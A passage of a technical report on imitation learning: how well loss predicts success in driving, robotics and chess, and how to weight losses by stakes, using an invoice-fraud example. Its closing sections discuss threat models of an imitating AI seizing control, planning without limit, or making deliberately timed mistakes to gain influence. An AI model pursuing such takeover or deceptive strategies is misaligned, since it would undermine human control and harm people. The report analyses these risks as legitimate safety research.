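The correlation rose to 0.61 with absolute error, which puts less emphasis on large mistakes than squared error does, and to 0.65 when the measure counted only whether the model steered left, right or straight. Multiplying each error by the car's speed is a plausible way to account for stakes, since a steering mistake at high speed does more damage, but it brought no further improvement over absolute error.

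Changing the test data helped more. Squared error had a correlation of 0.77 with success when the test images included views from cameras pointing 30 degrees to each side. These views resemble the road ahead after the car has drifted off course. The link between error and success was therefore weak partly because recordings of a good driver contain few examples of recovering from a mistake. Changing how the average weights decisions cannot add situations that are missing from the data.

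Codevilla and colleagues also examined three models that other researchers had trained on real dashboard videos to choose among going straight, stopping, turning left and turning right. The best model was right in 83% of cases overall and in 90% when the driver went straight, but in only 51% of turns. The weakest was right in 78% of cases overall and 32% of turns, so the two models differed much more on turns than they did overall. Turns were the hardest for these models, but Codevilla and colleagues did not measure how many of the wrong predictions would have caused an accident.

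Sampling each range of steering angles equally often can help with turns. Codevilla and colleagues found that it raised success in the unfamiliar town from 36% to 56%, a difference of only five routes out of 25, while squared error hardly changed. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, a similar weighting of rare actions made driving worse, so rarity alone doesn't reliably show which actions need more weight.

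### Choosing a robot by its validation loss

Developers commonly save copies of a model during training and keep the one with the lowest loss on held-out data, known as the validation loss. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) tried this with models that learned to control simulated robot arms from recordings of human operators. When the task was to place a square nut on a rod, the best copy succeeded 80.7% of the time, while the copy with the lowest validation loss succeeded 2.7% of the time. In a task where two arms pass a hammer between them, the figures were 64.0% and 0.7%.

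These policies predict a mixture of Gaussian distributions over actions, which developers normally fit by log loss, so the result is closer to language modeling than most robot experiments are. Validation loss was lowest early in training, while success kept rising long afterwards. The policies' growing confidence alone could produce that pattern, so the result doesn't show that they copied decisive actions worst.

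Suppose an early copy predicts a gripper position that is off by 10 millimeters, with a standard deviation of 10 millimeters. A later copy is off by 8 millimeters, with a standard deviation of 2 millimeters. The later copy's prediction is closer to the operator's action, but its log loss is 5.9 nats higher because its standard deviation is so small relative to its error. If 8 millimeters is close enough to pick up the nut, the extra loss does no harm.

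In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) found something similar in policies that generate actions by removing noise. During training, the validation loss of one such policy, Diffusion Policy, rose to between 3.5 and 5.1 times its early value, while the error in the actions it produced stayed level or fell by up to 29%. The loss measures how well the network removes noise from actions at every noise level, but the robot carries out only the finished action.

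Cowling compared four kinds of policy in 930 trials of a cheap robot arm that had to put a green ball in a basket. None of the policies trains on log loss. Diffusion Policy had the lowest action error on held-out demonstrations, though that error comparison slightly favors it because Cowling scored its predictions over a shorter stretch of future movement than the others'. It succeeded in 3 of 110 trials. In 96% of the trials with this policy, the arm never left its resting position.

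The recordings began with a pause before the operator moved, during which the right prediction is to stay still. The decision to start takes up very little of a recording, which lasts about 535 frames. But every demonstration contains that decision, so the policy had up to 200 examples of it. After Cowling cut the pauses from the training data, success rose from 2 of 40 trials to 34 of 70. Removing the frames that trained the wrong habit fixed a decisive error without any weighting.

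Lighting was also part of the problem. The laboratory was darker during the trials than during the demonstrations. In brighter light, the arm started in 16 of 50 trials instead of 2. Held-out demonstrations recorded under the same conditions as the training data can't reveal such a problem.

For SmolVLA, another of the policies, action error predicted success well in trials where the arm started moving. The rank correlation between the two was −0.81, where −1 would mean that a lower error always went with a higher success rate. Cowling also compared SmolVLA with π0.5, the model that Ciftci and colleagues used on their real robot. The two had almost the same action error. When the arm started moving, SmolVLA succeeded in 71% of trials and π0.5 in 73%. Over all trials, SmolVLA succeeded in 38% and π0.5 in 73%, and nearly all of that difference came from the single decision to start moving.

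### Errors that don't matter

Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, argue that robot policies often have their largest errors where little is at stake. A robot can carry a bottle across a table along many paths, so its path may differ a lot from the operator's. At the grasp, the operator has less freedom and a small error matters. Cube stacking shows the reverse pattern. Both patterns can occur because the error while carrying depends on how much the demonstrators vary their paths, while the error at the grasp depends on how well the policy has learned to grasp.

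Huang and colleagues used an AI system to mark the segments of each recording where precision mattered, such as grasping or inserting, and measured error only in those segments. Across 27 simulated policies, this strengthened the rank correlation between error and success from −0.61 to −0.78. Smoothing the predictions, as the robot does in use, and allowing for small differences in timing strengthened it further to −0.87. The full method picked the best policy, while the policy with the lowest ordinary error had a success rate 42.5 percentage points lower.

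The ordinary error in this comparison was the median over all frames, which barely changes when a small share of frames have large errors. An average would have reflected those errors, so the comparison may make standard practice look worse than it is. The method was also less reliable when different operators had recorded the training and validation data, because differences in their style then raised the policy's error.

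The marked segments are used to evaluate policies, not to train them, so they aren't evidence that weighting would help. But even a rough judgment of importance can be useful, since moving each segment forward or backward by up to 40% of its length hardly weakened the correlation. If AI systems can mark important moments in a video this well, they might also be able to mark them in a transcript of office work, where nobody can run an adversary against real suppliers.

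### Human moves in chess

Chess offers a huge record of human decisions and a reliable way to value them. A chess program such as Stockfish can estimate the chance of winning after any move, so researchers can calculate the stakes of a position without looking at what the player did. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) trained a network called Maia to predict the moves of ordinary players on the website Lichess. They made nine versions, each trained on players of a different skill level and most accurate for players near that level.

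Predicting people's chess moves is different from playing well. Stockfish predicted strong players better than weak ones, and limiting its search depth did not make it play like weaker players. Its strongest version predicted almost all players best, including much weaker ones. Maia predicted moves much more accurately than Stockfish because it learned people's habits, including their mistakes.

Comparing a model's accuracy on good and bad moves can mislead as a test of whether it copies consequential decisions badly, because even a perfect imitator can have a high loss on blunders. Suppose 70% of players find the one good move in a position and the other 30% are split evenly among ten bad ones. A perfect imitator gives the good move a probability of 0.70 and each bad move 0.03. Its loss is 0.36 nats on the good move and 3.5 nats on each bad one.

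A fair test would take positions that many people have faced and compare the model's probabilities with how often players chose each move. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg did something close to this with a separate network, which predicted whether a significant share of players would blunder in the most popular positions. *Maia-2* (2024), a later model that covers all skill levels, has a test set of 450,000 positions with Stockfish's evaluations. With data like these, researchers could group positions by how much is at stake and measure how much of the loss in each group a better model could remove.

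Exact imitation may also be the wrong goal for a model meant to win. In the example, a perfect copy of the human players blunders 30% of the time, while a model that always plays the most probable move never blunders. Lowering the temperature sharpens the model's probabilities, which moves it toward that policy and works like a vote among the players it learned from.

Edwin Zhang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect in *Transcendence*, where a model trained on weak players' games beat all of them when sampled at a low temperature. They traced the gain mainly to large improvements in a small share of positions, as one would expect if most moves matter little. A model can therefore play better by copying people imperfectly in just the positions that matter. But where most players make the same mistake, lowering the temperature makes the model almost certain to repeat it.

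### Training only on the choices

Another approach is to compute the loss only on decisions. Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) did this with Centaur, which they describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They fine-tuned a Llama language model on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. The instructions and results stayed in the text as context, but only the tokens that recorded a participant's choice counted toward the loss.

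If each choice takes one token and the text around it takes 19, then 95% of the tokens in an ordinary average loss have nothing to do with how people choose. A model could lower that loss by learning the standard wording of the instructions. Removing the surrounding tokens from the loss makes training depend on the participants' choices.

Centaur's training gives choices a weight of one and all other text a weight of zero. These weights depend only on context, because the format of a transcript shows where each choice will appear, so the ideal model still gives every option its true frequency. But a choice worth a few cents gets the same weight as one worth much more.

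The developer of an office assistant could do the same if the assistant acts through fixed commands, such as paying an invoice or placing a call. This would be harder in free-form email, because a decision to pay may come mid-sentence or follow from something the writer leaves out.

### From robots to language

Critical moments in the robot experiments are rare only within each task. Every recording of cube stacking includes a grasp, so a policy trained on 974 recordings has at least 974 grasps to learn from. Cowling trained some policies on as few as 12 demonstrations, but every demonstration included the decision to start. The fraudulent request, by contrast, appears in only one email thread out of ten thousand. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about decisive situations that most recordings lack, and weighting a handful of examples more heavily can't make them more varied.

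A small mistake is also harder to define for tokens than for robot movements. A robot's gripper can be off by a millimeter or a centimeter, and SCRIM searches among the smallest errors for the most harmful one. Tokens have no such scale, since "pay" is not a slightly inaccurate version of "telephone". The closest equivalent is replacing a token with the model's second or third choice, as in the experiments on critical tokens. In those experiments, high stakes occurred at tokens the model predicted confidently, much as the peg-insertion policy was accurate at its critical states.

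The copycat problem may carry over more directly. Suppose a log shows an assistant approving fifty genuine invoices in a row. Past approvals predict the next entry, so a model could score well by continuing the pattern without reading the invoice. A developer could apply Wen and colleagues' method by training a small model on past decisions alone and giving more weight to the entries it predicts badly. Some of those entries would be frauds that the assistant caught. Others would be invoices that it queried for no reason, and the main model would learn to make more of those queries too.

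## Weighting the loss by consequences, and the case for imitating humans

Someone has to supply the weights before a training program can count catching a fraud more heavily than placing a comma. Reinforcement learning researchers have two well-developed ways to bring consequences into a loss. One gives more weight to actions that turned out well, and the other penalizes a prediction only for the error it causes in an estimate of value.

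### Weighting actions by how they turned out

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, proposed a simple way to learn from recordings that include rewards. Their method first estimates V(x), the average total reward that follows context x in the recordings. It then minimizes log loss with a weight on each recorded action:

$$-\sum_t \exp\left(\frac{R_t-V(x_t)}{\beta}\right)\log p(a_t\mid x_t)$$

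R_t is the total reward that followed the action. Subtracting V(x_t) gives an estimate of the advantage A, which is how much better the action turned out than the demonstrator's choices usually do in that context. A smaller β makes the weights more extreme. These are action weights, so the ideal policy is no longer a copy of the demonstrator:

$$p(a\mid x)=\frac{q(a\mid x)\,e^{A(x,a)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

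Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a careless clerk phones to check 90% of fraudulent requests to pay into a new bank account and pays the other 10%. A call costs 5 euros and a fraudulent payment costs 20,000. With β at 5,000 euros, the ideal model phones to check 99.8% of these requests.

The method changes nothing for the assistant in the earlier examples, which always telephones. Because the assistant never does anything else, telephoning has an advantage of zero and a weight of exp(0), or 1, the same as a comma. Advantage measures how an action compares with the demonstrator's usual behavior, not how much is at stake. The method can filter out a demonstrator's mistakes, but it gives no extra weight to rare decisions that the demonstrator always gets right, and those decisions are the main worry about log loss.

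On recordings from simulated robots, the method's policies did as well as the demonstrators or better. Performance fell noticeably when Peng and colleagues left V(x) out of the weight. Subtracting V(x) multiplies every action's weight in a context by the same factor, so in theory it changes only the context weights and not the ideal policy. The drop suggests that context weights matter a good deal in real networks, though the researchers' cap on very large weights may explain part of it.

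Later comparisons have mostly favored other methods over advantage-weighted regression. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) tested several ways of turning the same value estimates into a policy. One alternative directly trains the policy to choose actions with higher estimated value, and uses log loss to keep it close to the recorded actions. It matched or beat advantage-weighted regression in 15 of 16 settings, and on one walking task it scored 191 while advantage-weighted regression scored 99. A likely reason is that a few recordings dominate the weighted loss, since one with a weight of e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a weight of e². The alternative can also move beyond the recorded actions toward ones with higher estimated value, which helps only if the estimate is right.

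*$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025), which describes a successor to the robot model π0.5, also found that advantage-weighted regression performed far worse than another method. In laundry folding, advantage-weighted regression reached a reasonable success rate but worked much more slowly. The better method weights all the recordings equally and adds a text label to each action, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". The model learns to imitate both kinds, and users then ask it for the positive kind. This avoids throwing data away, but it doesn't make a rare decision count for more.

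### Objective mismatch

Some systems learn to predict how their surroundings will respond to an action, then use the predictions to plan. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such a system has two separate objectives:

$$\text{Training: } \max_\theta \sum_i \log p_\theta(s'_i\mid s_i,a_i) \qquad \text{Control: } \max_{a_t,\ldots,a_{t+T}} \mathbb{E}\sum_{i=t}^{t+T} r(s_i,a_i)$$

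Here s′ is the state that follows action a in state s, and r is the reward. The first objective is ordinary log loss on the next state and doesn't contain the reward.

The researchers trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running animal. On recordings of expert behavior, models with better likelihood tended to earn more reward. On data that covered the whole range of states, likelihood and reward had no clear relation. The researchers then searched for small changes that would make a cart model with a reward of 176 fail without lowering its likelihood. Changing only the last layer, about 1% of the parameters, cut the reward to 98 and slightly improved the likelihood. The altered model's plans differed from the original's mainly at a single moment.

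This was a deliberate attack, so it shows that such models can have a good average score, not that ordinary training produces them. A later survey, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), reports that predictive accuracy is often uncorrelated with the quality of the resulting actions.

Lambert and colleagues used a context weight that emphasized states near an expert's path. With this weighting, the cart learned from fewer examples. But performance declined when the training data stayed too close to that path, because the model couldn't handle small departures from it. The method also requires knowing the best path in advance.

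Value-aware model learning builds the value into the loss itself. *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces the idea to work by Farahmand and colleagues in 2017. In a common version, the loss for one state and action is

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}[V(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{p}[V(s')]\Big)^2$$

where p̂ is the model's prediction, p the true distribution and V a value function. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the idea, the model should be wrong only in ways that don't matter for value. Applied to an imitator, the same principle would penalize the value gap G(x), and the choice between "Kind regards" and "Best regards" would cost nothing.

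Nobody knows V while the model is still learning, so practical versions use the current estimate of V and alternate between updating the model and updating the estimate. The loss also doesn't penalize errors about anything V omits. If V counts the firm's money but not the distress of an unpaid supplier, the model doesn't have to predict the distress.

Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, found that when models make random predictions, training can also favor a model that always predicts the average over an accurate one. Suppose half of a group of payments are fraudulent, so that each payment loses either nothing or 20,000 euros. An accurate model predicts each outcome half the time. If training compares one sampled prediction with one actual outcome, they differ by 20,000 euros half the time, and the average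 squared error, measured in thousands of euros, is 200. A model that always predicts a loss of 10,000 euros has an error of only 100, though no payment loses that amount.

Voelcker and colleagues correct this by drawing several predictions from the model and subtracting their estimated variance. Even then, the accurate model and the one that always predicts 10,000 score equally well, because they give the same expected value. Log loss would always give the accurate one a better score. A value-aware loss therefore lacks the property that makes log loss attractive for imitation, which is that only an exact copy gets the best score.

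### Where estimates of stakes come from

Peng and colleagues' method needs a reward recorded with the demonstrations. SCRIM needs a program that checks whether each attempt succeeded, and its critic learns to predict failure from the results. The rollout experiments on mathematics used a program that checked the final answer. For *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, human raters judged each attempt by several standards, and the researchers combined those judgments into a single success label. The reward subtracted one for every time step and a large constant for failure. That formula reflects a judgment about how much speed matters compared with reliability.

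People can also reveal what matters without writing a formula. *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) lets a person take over when a robot goes wrong. Training gives the person's corrections a high weight and tries to limit the influence of the robot's actions just before them, on the assumption that the person took over because they judged those actions to be bad. This works only if someone notices the problem in time. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* adds that interruptions disturb the task and that even experts don't correct consistently. The weights Li and colleagues gave to moments when a robot arm met resistance need no success labels, but they depend on the designers' belief that those are the moments that matter.

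Researchers can check a critic against demonstrations of known quality. In *AWLS* (2026), a critic for robot hands gave clean demonstrated actions 2.1 to 2.6 times the weight of noisy ones. But the critic learned from the same success test used to evaluate the robot, so the check can't show whether that test measures the right thing.

A learned critic is also limited by the shortage of examples it is supposed to remedy. *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (2026) notes that a critic may be uninformative until the learner has had some success, in which case the weights have little effect. The same applies to failures. A firm that has never lost money to fraud has no records from which a critic could learn what a fraudulent payment costs.

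### What a wrong weight does

Imitation was attractive because it doesn't require anyone to specify what matters. Weighting the loss by stakes does require this, and people can get the weights wrong, as they can with a reward. The harm from a wrong weight depends on whether it applies to contexts or to actions.

In the earlier example, a model had ten units of capacity to divide among commas, delivery dates and changed bank accounts. The table gives the expected cost of the model's mistakes when the developer misjudges one of the costs by a factor of 1,000 and so sets the wrong context weight.

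| Context weights | Capacity (units) | Error left on bank accounts (nats) | Cost per million tokens (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.693 | 10,090 |
| Correct costs | 10 | 0.003 | 180 |
| Fraudulent payment valued at 20 euros | 10 | 0.311 | 5,400 |
| Missing comma valued at 10 euros | 10 | 0.031 | 1,150 |
| Fraudulent payment valued at 20 euros | 30 | 0.0004 | 8 |

Both misjudgments waste capacity, though in this example either is still better than no weights. In the last row, where the model has more capacity, the mistake makes almost no difference because the ideal solution is still to telephone every time. In a model with limited capacity, however, bad context weights can be worse than none, as Ciftci and colleagues found when they weighted robot states by distance to the object.

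Weighting actions by their recorded rewards can favor the wrong action. Suppose one in a thousand requests to send a payment to a new bank account is fraudulent, and nobody can tell which without telephoning. An unchecked payment loses 20 euros on average, while a call costs 5, and the manager telephones 95% of the time. But fraud is discovered months later, so the recorded rewards include only the cost of calls, and telephoning looks 5 euros worse than paying without a call.

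When the reward leaves out fraud losses, the ideal model under advantage weights with β at 2 euros telephones 61% of the time, and unchecked payments rise from 5% to 39%. With β at 1 euro, it telephones 11% of the time. More data and a larger model bring the trained model closer to this wrong target. When the reward includes fraud losses and β is 2 euros, the ideal model telephones more than 99.99% of the time. The same method can therefore greatly improve on the manager or do far worse, depending on the reward.

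The dilemma is therefore much milder for context weights. Someone has to say which situations deserve care, but the demonstrations still determine what to do in them. For example, a manager can tell a new clerk to be careful with changes to bank details and let the clerk learn the procedure by watching. The model also can't lower its weighted loss by exploiting a mistake in the weights, because its score in each context depends only on how well it matches the demonstrator.

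### Remedies that need less judgment of value

Like a context weight, collecting more demonstrations of a rare decision raises its frequency, but it also adds variety. This makes it the best-supported remedy when there are too few examples. In the earlier calculation for a simple class of policies, about a thousand recordings of a decision were enough to rule out complete failure on it. If staging a fraudulent request and recording the response took 15 minutes, a thousand recordings would take 250 hours.

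Someone still has to decide which situations to stage. Ciftci and colleagues note that demonstrators who want to show a robot how to recover have to anticipate the critical moments themselves. Tasks where small errors do a lot of damage can also require a very large number of demonstrations. In *When Robots Outweigh Objects* (2026), a heavy robot pushing a light T-shaped object needed 16 times as many demonstrations to match a light robot that had learned to push a heavy T from 100. Even with the largest dataset, the heavy robot performed worse than the light one.

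Another remedy is to ask the demonstrator when the model is uncertain. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen and Hutter, 2021) analyzes an imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and assigns the remaining probability to asking for help. Suppose one plausible model of the demonstrator assigns probability 0.9 to telephoning and 0.1 to paying, and another assigns 0.3 and 0.7. The imitator uses the lower figure for each action, so it telephones with probability 0.3, pays with probability 0.1 and asks for help with probability 0.6.

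"Fully General Online Imitation Learning" proves that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting, there is an upper limit on its probability when the imitator acts instead. The imitator's questions to the demonstrator also quickly become rarer. Of all the remedies, this one comes closest to protecting rare, high-stakes decisions without a statement of which outcomes matter, because nobody has to name the bad events in advance. But the proof assumes that the true demonstrator is among the models the imitator considers, and the full calculation requires far too much computation for a real network.

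Practical systems use rougher measures of uncertainty, such as entropy, which can fail where help matters most. For example, a model that is confident it should pay a fraudster wouldn't ask for help. In the cliff-token experiments, at most about one uncertain token in a hundred was decisive, so a model that asked for help at every uncertain token would ask about a hundred or more questions for each useful one.

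The quality of the answers matters too. *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* studies a learner that asks a vision-language model for help when its own entropy is high. If the teacher suggests a plausible but wrong action, copying it makes the learner more confident in the mistake, so it asks less often in similar situations. The paper proposes weighting the teacher's actions by their estimated advantage, so that how strongly the learner imitates each action again depends on reward.

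A third possibility is to have demonstrators record their reasoning before they act. The decision to telephone might take one token. An entry such as "The account number differs from the one on file, so I will check with the supplier" takes about twenty, and the decision then follows almost automatically. Some of the recorded steps would also appear in ordinary cases. If the assistant compared account numbers before every payment and wrote down the result, the training data would contain that comparison thousands of times for each fraud. In the earlier example, the model began to devote capacity to a skill once the decisions that used it came up about 27 times per million tokens.

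There is little evidence on whether this works. The robot model in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* writes a short description of its next step, such as "pick up the coffee cup", before it chooses a movement, but the experiments don't compare it with a version that skips the text. It also takes more of the demonstrators' time and makes the training set larger. People may also write down a tidy justification instead of what led to the decision, and a model could learn to produce the justification without learning to decide carefully.

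### How far the safety argument depends on errors

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that no human has gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI system that took control and let people die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human. An advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well, so it would not do this.

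Imitating humans well has to mean more than having a low average loss. People have never been in a position to seize control of the world, so recordings contain no such contexts, and what the model would do in them doesn't affect the average. For those contexts, Cohen and Hutter argue that a model that acted like a human most of the time but pursued some goal without limit in a few special cases would be needlessly complicated, and that an advanced learning algorithm would favor the simpler explanation.

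The errors this report has mostly discussed are also unlikely to cause extinction. Taking over the world would require a long series of skilled actions toward one end. A model that lacks the capacity or the examples to handle fraud fails differently, by sending money to the wrong account. So the argument about extinction doesn't depend much on whether log loss neglects rare decisions. It also doesn't rule out ordinary accidents, which could still be very serious if the imitator controlled dangerous equipment.

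One objection that Cohen and Hutter answer depends entirely on where errors occur. In 2016, Christiano suggested that a powerful predictor might give significant weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are producing the data it sees. Such beings could match human behavior almost always and make a few well-timed mistakes to gain influence over our world. Those few mistakes would barely raise the hypothesis's average loss. Cohen and Hutter reply that this hypothesis is much more complicated than the alternatives, because it has to explain the beings and their scheme as well as the human data. Since the data can't distinguish the hypotheses until a mistake occurs, the dispute is about how much weight a predictor would give each one beforehand.

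David Krueger raised a different danger in the 2019 post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*. Human decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible model that imitates them may learn to plan, but perhaps not exactly as humans do. For example, a person plans only so far ahead, but the model might learn to plan without that limit and could then pursue its goals in dangerous ways. Krueger was quite uncertain about this, and allowed that mistakes in imitating a human "may be relatively harmless".

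Cohen and Hutter answer that even very thorough human effort looks nothing like taking over the world to make sure of a result, so the data would rule out the unlimited planner. Whether the data would do so depends partly on how errors are distributed. The two planners would write nearly identical replies to most emails and would differ where a long plan is useful. Log loss will separate them if the recordings contain many such situations, but if there are very few, a limited model could keep the wrong planner with almost no increase in loss. However, no weighting of tokens is sure to remove the main danger Krueger describes, which is a mistaken goal or horizon inside the model.

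Adding weights can also move a system outside the scope of Cohen and Hutter's argument. They contrast imitators with systems that plan over the long term to maximize a reward, and suggest that regulators treat the two differently. Advantage-weighted regression targets the same behavior as maximizing reward with a penalty for departing from the demonstrator. As β shrinks, the trained system becomes less of an imitator. A context weight keeps human behavior as the target, so the argument still applies to a system trained with one.

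Christiano's essay on Arbital deals most directly with how errors are distributed. He expects that most realistic systems won't be able to match people exactly in any rich domain, even if they are superhuman in other ways. An imitator's behavior then depends on how it approximates the human behavior it can't match. Imitation works well enough if the errors fall on commas, but not if they fall on decisions about payments.

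Weights can't fix the problem with Christiano's block-stacking robot, because they only multiply the loss on actions the human took. The robot needs a reason to value a stacked pile in itself. Christiano therefore thinks it is sensible to fall back on maximization, either by inferring the human's goals or by having a rater score how well the robot's actions reproduce the intended behavior. The rater would have to know what the blocks were for in order to prefer slow stacking to a perfect imitation of failure.
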